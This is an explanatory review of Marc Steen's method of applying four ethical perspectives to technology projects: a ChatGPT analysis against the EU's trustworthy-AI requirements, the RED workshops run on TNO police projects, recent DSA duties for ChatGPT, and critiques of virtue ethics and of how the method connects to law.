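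2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, gives accurate and reliable results, and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and looks after the quality of its data.
4. Transparency: people can trace where results come from, get an explanation, and know that they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system treats people without unfair bias, and they can contest its decisions.
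6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system does no harm to society or nature.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

Combining these requirements with the four perspectives produces a grid of 28 cells. The authors remark that one could write an article or a book about each. Within a cell, a team can look at individuals, an organisation that uses the system, and society. The authors particularly value the organisational level because an organisation can decide how to use a chatbot, even if it has little influence on the chatbot's maker. They avoid the word "impact" because society also shapes how people use a technology.

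The requirement of human agency and oversight shows how the grid works. A consequentialist can start with individuals, such as journalists who use ChatGPT to write faster and improve their grammar. Because they work faster, their organisation may cut jobs, which harms the people who lose them and, if many organisations do the same, society as well. A team that looked only at individual users would probably miss this harm.

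For duty ethics, Steen and his co-authors return to Kant's principle that one should never treat people merely as a means. ChatGPT should therefore strengthen people's abilities, not reduce people to tools for someone else's goals. They discuss an organisation that uses a chatbot instead of a person to answer its customers. Customers may find it empowering to get help at any hour if the chatbot works, but if it doesn't, they may feel the organisation has denied them autonomy or even dignity.

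For virtue ethics, the authors look for the mean between accepting everything ChatGPT writes and hardly daring to use it. Someone who finds this mean treats ChatGPT as an assistant, examines its text critically and selects what to keep. Social media companies funded by advertising have weakened people's self-control by competing for their attention, and the authors expect similar or worse effects if companies combine social media with tools like ChatGPT.

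The authors leave relational ethics until they discuss the requirement of fairness. There they consider the power that companies and states gain when people use their chatbots to search for information, and who gets a say in how such systems develop.

This part of the analysis covers agency much better than oversight. The University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems* lists three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. For an insurance company's chatbot, these might mean that an employee approves each answer, that an employee monitors conversations and can step in, or that managers decide whether customers should discuss claims with a chatbot at all. Steen and his colleagues mention that people need to be able to supervise ChatGPT, but they don't compare these forms of oversight under any of the four perspectives, so a team with a real project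 would have to do that itself.

A full analysis would also require talking to the people involved. The ChatGPT paper covers only the first step of Steen's process, identifying issues, and leaves out dialogues and decisions. In his earlier essay on ChatGPT, Steen describes how such a dialogue could start. A developer is working on an algorithm that helps mortgage advisers determine what loan a customer can get. The developer shows the advisers a sketch and asks how the algorithm would affect their job satisfaction, their autonomy and their customers' experiences. The answers could easily include something that four researchers would not think of.

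### Which perspectives were useful where?

For each requirement, the authors marked which perspectives contributed most. They also marked the requirements to which technical analysis contributed most, because ethical reflection alone cannot establish how accurate a chatbot is. The table below gives the number of marks and lists the requirements that received none.

| Approach | Marks out of seven | Requirements without a mark |
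|---|---|---|
| Duty ethics | 7 | None |
| Virtue ethics | 6 | Robustness |
| Consequentialism | 5 | Transparency, accountability |
| Relational ethics | 5 | Human agency, robustness |
| Technical analysis | 4 | Human agency, privacy, accountability |

Duty ethics is the only perspective with a mark for every requirement. Steen and his co-authors do not find this surprising, because the expert group drew on law, which overlaps with duty ethics. The guidelines are based on fundamental rights, and a requirement is itself a kind of duty. The full score therefore has more to do with the list of requirements than with ChatGPT. If they had started from a list of possible harms, consequentialism would probably have scored highest.

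Relational ethics was useful for five requirements, mainly those concerned with how people deal with one another. One was transparency, which engineers may think of as documenting data and explaining output. Steen and his colleagues recall ELIZA, a simple chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a therapist in the 1960s. People credited it with intelligence and empathy even after Weizenbaum had explained how basic it was. A team therefore also needs to observe how people respond to its chatbot, because an accurate explanation may not correct their impression of it. Steen and his colleagues also worry that people who use ChatGPT uncritically will themselves start to communicate in a formulaic, machine-like way.

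The authors marked virtue ethics as useful for six requirements. For privacy, it draws attention to people's need for room to explore ideas and make up their own minds, which a team can easily forget if it thinks only about protecting data. Robustness is the only requirement for which the authors saw little use for either relational ethics or virtue ethics. Under robustness, they discuss how strict a chatbot's safeguards should be and what its maker owes to users. In slides for a 2023 talk, Steen compared the duty to deliver a reliable chatbot with the duties that already apply to food and drugs.

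A perspective can be relevant to a topic even where the table has no mark. Relational ethics has no mark for human agency, although the authors say it can help to examine how automated customer service affects people's dignity and autonomy. They discuss related matters under fairness instead. Anyone who used the table to decide which questions to skip could therefore miss an important one. The marks also record the judgement of only four colleagues, and nobody has reported asking a second group to fill in the table independently. Doing so would take little effort and would show how much the results depend on who does the analysis.

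Starting from a fixed list can also mean missing an issue. The expert group did not discuss copyright, which became a major dispute once companies had trained chatbots on texts without their writers' permission. The paper adds copyright under privacy and data governance. Asking whose rights a system affects would soon have led a team to these writers, so the open questions of the four perspectives can make up for gaps in the list.

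Steen and his colleagues consider completeness unrealistic in industry and allow organisations to focus on particular requirements, such as privacy, and to position their products accordingly. This advice is sensible for planning a meeting but too lenient for judging a product, because a chatbot with excellent privacy can still discriminate, and the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence expects AI systems to meet all seven requirements throughout their life cycle.

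### What has changed since 2024

The paper describes ChatGPT as it was in 2024, and some of its facts are now out of date. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI has fully integrated web search into ChatGPT, and that this function has 159.1 million users in the European Union. Steen and his colleagues discussed transparency mainly in terms of training data and explanations of the output. A team repeating their analysis today would also need to ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and what happens to news publishers if fewer readers visit their sites.

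Vermeulen and Lemoine also report that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe. This makes the paper's comparison with social media more relevant, since OpenAI now has a similar reason to hold people's attention. Finding out whether ChatGPT weakens users' self-control would still require research on those users.

The legal duties have also grown. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the EU's law on online services on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections, among other things. It will also have to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties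 cover several questions that the 2024 paper recommended asking.

It is not yet clear how far they extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment as a "related system", but the Commission has not designated that function separately. Steen and his colleagues also found in 2024 that ChatGPT had no mechanism for obtaining redress for harm. Audits and risk assessments may prevent some harm, but they do not give individual users a way to complain about it.

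## Does the method help project teams, and what are its limits?

Steen, Neef and Schaap (2021), in *A Method for Rapid Ethical Deliberation in Research and Innovation Projects*, describe trying the four perspectives with four project teams at TNO. They chose the half-joking name Rapid Ethical Deliberation, or RED, to attract engineers used to rapid prototyping.

Other methods for bringing ethics into a project take more work than Steen's. In Ethical Parallel Research, an ethicist leads a series of discussions with the developers over a longer period. Ethical Impact Assessment has six stages, with several pages of questions for each. Steen and his two co-authors think highly of such methods and borrowed from them, but believe that researchers and designers find them hard to use.

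### An hour with the four perspectives

A RED session brings together one or two members of a project team and one or two facilitators. They first meet for about half an hour, several days before the workshop, so that the facilitators can learn about the project and the team knows what to expect. The team is responsible for the content and any follow-up, and the facilitators are responsible for the process.

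The workshop itself takes about an hour. The team explains in a sentence or two what problem the project should solve, and walks the facilitators through one possible solution in practical terms. It then names potential ethical issues, if necessary with the help of a list of values such as privacy, trust and freedom from bias. After that, everyone discusses the issues from the four perspectives. Each perspective comes with four prompts, including questions like these:

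- Consequentialism: who would enjoy the benefits and who would bear the harms? What unintended side effects could there be?
- Duty ethics: what duties or mandates does the organisation have? Does the innovation affect fundamental rights, such as dignity or equality?
- Virtue ethics: which virtues do the users need, and would the innovation help or hinder them in developing these? What training would they need?
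- Relational ethics: which relationships would change, for example between police officers and citizens, and would they get better or worse?

At the end of the workshop, the team writes down its conclusions, remaining questions and next actions. Steen and colleagues consider this step essential because it helps the team move the project forward. They also recommend a separate meeting to look back on the workshop. With larger groups, they have had four subgroups work on one perspective each and then share their findings.

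An hour is short for a workshop that covers four perspectives with four prompts each. If the opening and the conclusions take ten minutes each, ten minutes remain for each perspective, so a team has to choose what to discuss. The two-hour version that Steen later suggested would leave about twenty-five minutes for each. He and his co-authors describe the workshop as an "appetizer" that may lead a team to organise something more thorough.

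### Four projects for the police

All four projects concerned public safety and police work. Steen, Neef and Schaap picked projects that they expected to benefit from ethical deliberation. They took notes, asked the participants to review them, then discussed the notes among themselves. They looked especially for "aha" moments, in which participants saw their project differently or had a new idea.

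One team was working on a dashboard for emergencies. When someone calls the Dutch emergency number, 112, police officers need several minutes to reach the scene. Meanwhile, an operator in a real-time intelligence centre searches police data and social media for information about the incident and the people involved, which the emergency room passes on to the officers. The police were exploring whether algorithms could do part of this search. That could save time, but the operator might follow the system's output without thinking and overlook another explanation of the incident.

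When the team discussed good and bad consequences, it considered the operators' habits. Steen (2024), in *Ethische aspecten bij het ontwikkelen en toepassen van AI*, mentions confirmation bias, people's preference for information that supports what they already believe. The team came up with a system that would make operators aware of such biases, so that they could adjust their searches and look critically at the results. This would change the design, because designers aiming only for speed would have no reason to make operators stop and question their judgment.

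Using virtue ethics, the team discussed how operators can be both quick and thorough. A street fight calls for a different balance from a missing person case. The team suggested that the system could help operators divide their attention wisely between searching for information, interpreting it and informing the officers. Relational ethics drew attention to the officers' need for information they can both trust and act on. The team decided to explore how the system could encourage critical thinking, perhaps with a different "information profile" for each role.

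Another team discussed neighbourhood watch groups, in which residents share information and support each other, usually on WhatsApp. Some police officers already take part in separate groups for the administrators. With the new idea, "early detection", software would monitor the residents' own groups and alert the police before anyone called them. If someone wrote about a suspicious van, an operator could phone to ask for the number plate, look it up, and send an officer if anything seemed wrong.

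When the participants applied duty ethics, they found that the project had not settled which police task early detection would belong to. The police have a fairly clear duty to respond when someone calls 112, but early detection could be law enforcement, criminal investigation, emergency assistance or prevention, which have different mandates and procedures. The participants also wondered whether a WhatsApp group is a private or a public space, since this affects citizens' rights and what the police may do. They planned to ask the police where early detection would fit. One possibility was for the operator to classify each incident under one of the tasks.

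The team also discussed self-control, because conversations on social media escalate quickly. In his 2024 article, Steen adds an example of the mean. Dutch police cars carry the words "watchful" and "helpful", but an officer can be too watchful and keep an eye on everything, or too helpful and respond to every message. Residents should listen to both sides of a story and not jump to conclusions.

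Steen and his co-authors recorded no "aha" moment from consequentialism or relational ethics in this workshop. That is surprising, because a van driver whom the residents wrongly suspect would be an obvious subject for both. Steen does mention in 2024 that neighbours may stigmatise people because of their appearance.

A third team discussed citizens who track down and arrest people they suspect of sexual offences against children, and came up with a better handover to the police to prevent violence. The fourth team was considering a tool to assess young people's risk of becoming involved in organised crime, and realised that its partners might disagree on whether the tool should help vulnerable people or identify potential offenders.

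The table shows where Steen and his co-authors saw a fresh insight.

| Perspective | Citizens' arrests | Emergency dashboard | Neighbourhood watch | Youth crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | | x | | x | 2 |
| Duty ethics | x | | x | x | 3 |
| Virtue ethics | x | x | x | | 3 |
| Relational ethics | | x | | x | 2 |

Virtue ethics did as well as duty ethics, which is encouraging for Steen because he finds that teams rarely discuss character unprompted. The result for duty ethics may partly reflect the choice of projects, since the police have many formal duties, while a team developing a music app might have less to say about its mandate.

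It is also hard to tell which perspective led to an idea. In the youth crime project, the question about helping or catching people came up in 2021 after a discussion of the tool's positive outcomes. In 2024, Steen uses the same question to illustrate how relational ethics can be useful. Both perspectives may well have contributed, but then the separate marks in the table mean less. The 2021 account also gives duty ethics a mark for this project without explaining what the insight was.

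### How strong is the evidence?

The three researchers designed the method, ran the workshops and judged the results. They worked only with colleagues. Steen wrote in 2024 that about three team members attended each workshop, which would mean about a dozen participants in all. The researchers see being insiders as an advantage because the participants already trusted them, but participants who knew and liked them may also have judged the method more kindly.

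There was no comparison with other approaches either. The neighbourhood watch team might also have asked which police task it was serving during an hour of open discussion, or after using duty ethics alone. A researcher could test whether four perspectives are better than one by giving similar teams different versions of the workshop, then asking outsiders who don't know which version each team used to assess the issues the teams identify.

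Steen and his co-authors also did not follow the projects to see what became of the ideas. They explain that the projects were still under way, and that too many other things influence an innovation for them to isolate the effect of one method. This is a good reason not to credit RED with a better dashboard. But they could still have asked six months later whether anyone had talked to the police about early detection, and what the police had said.

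Steen and colleagues conclude that RED is usable and useful, and that ethical deliberation can promote creativity and strategic thinking. Their cases suggest that participants in a short workshop can identify a question important enough to take back to a client, which is a worthwhile result for a method that takes so little time. It is unknown how often this happens or whether it makes any difference to the technology. A search for the method's name returns no trial by people outside TNO, although an organisation could have used RED without publishing about it.

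Tests of a similar British method offer some indirect evidence about how much training time people need. *Rapid Ethics Assessment and Learning (REAL) method in policy decision-making* (Antanavičiūtė and Pykett, 2026) describes a tool for officials who must decide quickly, for example in a crisis. They use a table to assess how a policy would affect people's dignity, freedoms, relationships and surroundings. In four test sessions, 115 policymakers from 20 public organisations applied the tool to invented crises, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and care homes. At the largest session, more than 100 people had an hour to try a shortened version, with a facilitator at each table. Participants appreciated the structure, but the developers concluded that an hour was not enough training.

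This makes it less likely that a team could attend one RED workshop and then run the next one alone. An hour may still be enough for RED, because a RED team can rely on its facilitators, while the British officials were learning to use a tool themselves. Antanavičiūtė and Pykett think people can assess ethical issues quickly only if they have practised beforehand. Their evidence has some of the same weaknesses as Steen's, since they too evaluated their own method and relied on participants' opinions.

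Steen and his co-authors acknowledge that RED combines a little of several longer methods, with less depth and breadth, and that it can become a shallow exercise if the facilitators don't make room for critical questions. A team that holds one workshop and considers its ethical work done could easily end up with "ethics washing", in which an organisation looks more ethical than it is.

Steen and his co-authors also acknowledge that stakeholders were missing from the workshops. No police officers took part, and neither did the emergency operators or residents whose virtues the teams discussed. They left stakeholder involvement for later, partly because it would raise new questions about whom to invite and whose values should count. It is a pity that they postponed these questions, because relational ethics should help to answer them.

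### Does Steen expect too much of virtue?

Rebera points out that Steen's book lists limitations only for consequentialism and duty ethics, and thinks it omits two important objections to virtue ethics. A developer who has read about the pitfalls of adding up benefits, but not those of judging character, may therefore trust arguments about character too readily.

One limit is that virtues are rare and hard to attain. Steen suggests in his book that readers who find the word "virtue" archaic can think of superpowers instead, and Rebera asks whether it is realistic to strive for those. Rebera also wonders why people with imperfect virtues should be guided by them when developing a technology, instead of considering its consequences or people's rights.

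Steen has answered some of this elsewhere. In their article on virtue ethics and responsible innovation, Steen and colleagues accept that practising a virtue may feel awkward at first. They add that team members can complement each other: in one example, a project to save energy, Anne is good at spotting potential problems and Baz at imagining solutions. They write that virtue ethics is "not a panacea" and needs laws, policies and professional standards alongside it. In a note, they concede that practical wisdom is hard to test, because an observer sees only what people do, and people can act well without it.

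Steen recognises limits to virtue ethics in an academic journal, but not in the relevant chapter of his book for practitioners. His reply does not establish that imperfect virtue is a better guide than thinking about consequences. In a workshop with four perspectives, virtue doesn't have to be the better guide as long as questions about it bring up something that the other three perspectives miss, and the emergency dashboard is a reasonable example of this.

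The other omission is the objection from situationists, such as the philosopher John Doris, that circumstances influence behaviour more, and character less, than virtue ethicists suppose. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway, and those in a hurry were much less likely to stop and help. Rebera mentions mood and the presence of authority figures as other influences. Tollon (2024), in *Technology and the situationist challenge to virtue ethics*, has since brought this objection into the ethics of technology. The objection is relevant to project teams, who usually work to a deadline, often with a manager present.

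Steen and his co-authors do not discuss situationism in their article on virtue ethics, but Steen's later work contains the start of a reply. He rejects the idea that virtue is only about what happens inside one person. He writes that people develop virtues by dealing with others, and that Aristotle taught his students to create the conditions in which citizens can live well together. Steen also thinks organisations can help or hinder people in developing virtues. If circumstances strongly influence how people act, as situationists argue, an organisation that wants honest and careful developers has to give them time and safe opportunities to speak up.

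This is a good reply, but it concedes much of the objection. RED itself changes people's circumstances. A hesitant developer may never interrupt a planning meeting to ask who could suffer from a new feature, but will answer when a facilitator asks everyone. The facilitator makes up for some of the courage the developer lacks. An organisation that accepts the reply should worry at least as much about its agendas and deadlines as about the character of its staff.

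Other scholars doubt that the ethics of innovation should focus on individuals. René von Schomberg, whom Steen and colleagues quote, wrote in 2013 that an ethics of individuals' intentions, or of the consequences of their actions, does not suit innovation. Blok (2019) argues that virtue ethics is the wrong approach because practical wisdom is at odds with the nature of innovation. Both wrote about innovation in general, before Steen and his co-authors published RED.

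Steen, Sand and van de Poel reply to von Schomberg that moral demands only make sense when addressed to people. For example, one can ask the people who partly control an innovation system to make it more inclusive, but one cannot ask the system itself. The argument is convincing but limited, because many people on a project team control very little.

### Who can act on the answers?

Steen advises readers to allocate budgets to ethical methods, but Rebera expects many of them to reply that they have no control over budgets. Even willing managers may have little freedom. Applicants for research grants often have to specify their goals and products before they start, and a contract may oblige them to deliver exactly those. Changing direction later can be very expensive, and people may have built their careers on the original plan.

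Steen writes that people who know more have a greater responsibility for their actions. According to Rebera, someone who has learned a lot from the book but has no power to change anything may then wonder where their responsibility ends. He recognises that Steen discusses such barriers and that they have no easy solutions, but he would have liked examples of how people can overcome them.

RED's first meeting and workshop take a total of six hours of working time from two team members and two facilitators, which many teams could find without a special budget. Acting on the results is harder. After three of the four TNO workshops, the main action was to talk to the police or other partners, who were free to ignore what the team told them. Only the team with the dashboard could develop its main idea in its own design work.

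Steen acknowledges in his 2024 article that a workshop's success depends on who initiates it, who decides on the invitations and agenda, and who is responsible for the resulting actions. He suggests putting a shared problem at the centre instead of the technology, so that engineers and critics can work together. He also suggests cultivating virtues. A future user of the system needs courage to raise a concern when the agenda is already full, and a project leader needs practical wisdom to decide who should speak and when.

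Courage is hard for someone on a temporary contract who may annoy the person deciding on its renewal. It would help if the organisation agreed before the workshop who will respond to the team's questions, and by what date. That person should have the authority to change the project, but it might be better if they stayed away from the workshop, since people tend to speak more carefully in front of their boss. This would not give the team power over a client. Other methods have similar problems. Antanavičiūtė and Pykett list power relations, public participation and the risk of tokenism among the limitations of theirs.

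### Where does the law come in?

Finally, Rebera criticises Steen for paying too little attention to the relation between ethics and law. Steen complains that people reduce privacy to data protection, but Rebera thinks the problem is broader, because many organisations treat all of ethics as a matter of compliance. Anyone who tries to introduce Steen's approach is likely to encounter this attitude. Rebera adds that those who work on ethics and those who work on legal issues face similar difficulties and could often support each other. He grants that Steen's book briefly distinguishes legal from moral duties and encourages people from different disciplines to work together.

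The law plays a modest part in the method. Two of the four prompts for duty ethics are about fundamental rights and the rules that an innovation must comply with. In 2024, Steen went further and recommended that experts on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of a technology work with engineers, users and citizens throughout a project. To show that legal analysis can cover more than compliance with data protection rules, he cited the SyRI judgment, in which the court applied both those rules and the right to private life.

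This answers much of Rebera's criticism, provided that a lawyer is present. The neighbourhood watch workshop shows what can happen without one. Participants said they regarded WhatsApp groups as private because an American company owns the service. Ownership hardly settles the matter, since people who talk over a commercial telephone network also have a right to privacy, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects correspondence as well as private life. The group's size and how people join it could matter more. Steen's worksheet for RED workshops has a space for experts and stakeholders to invite next time, where this team could have listed a privacy lawyer.
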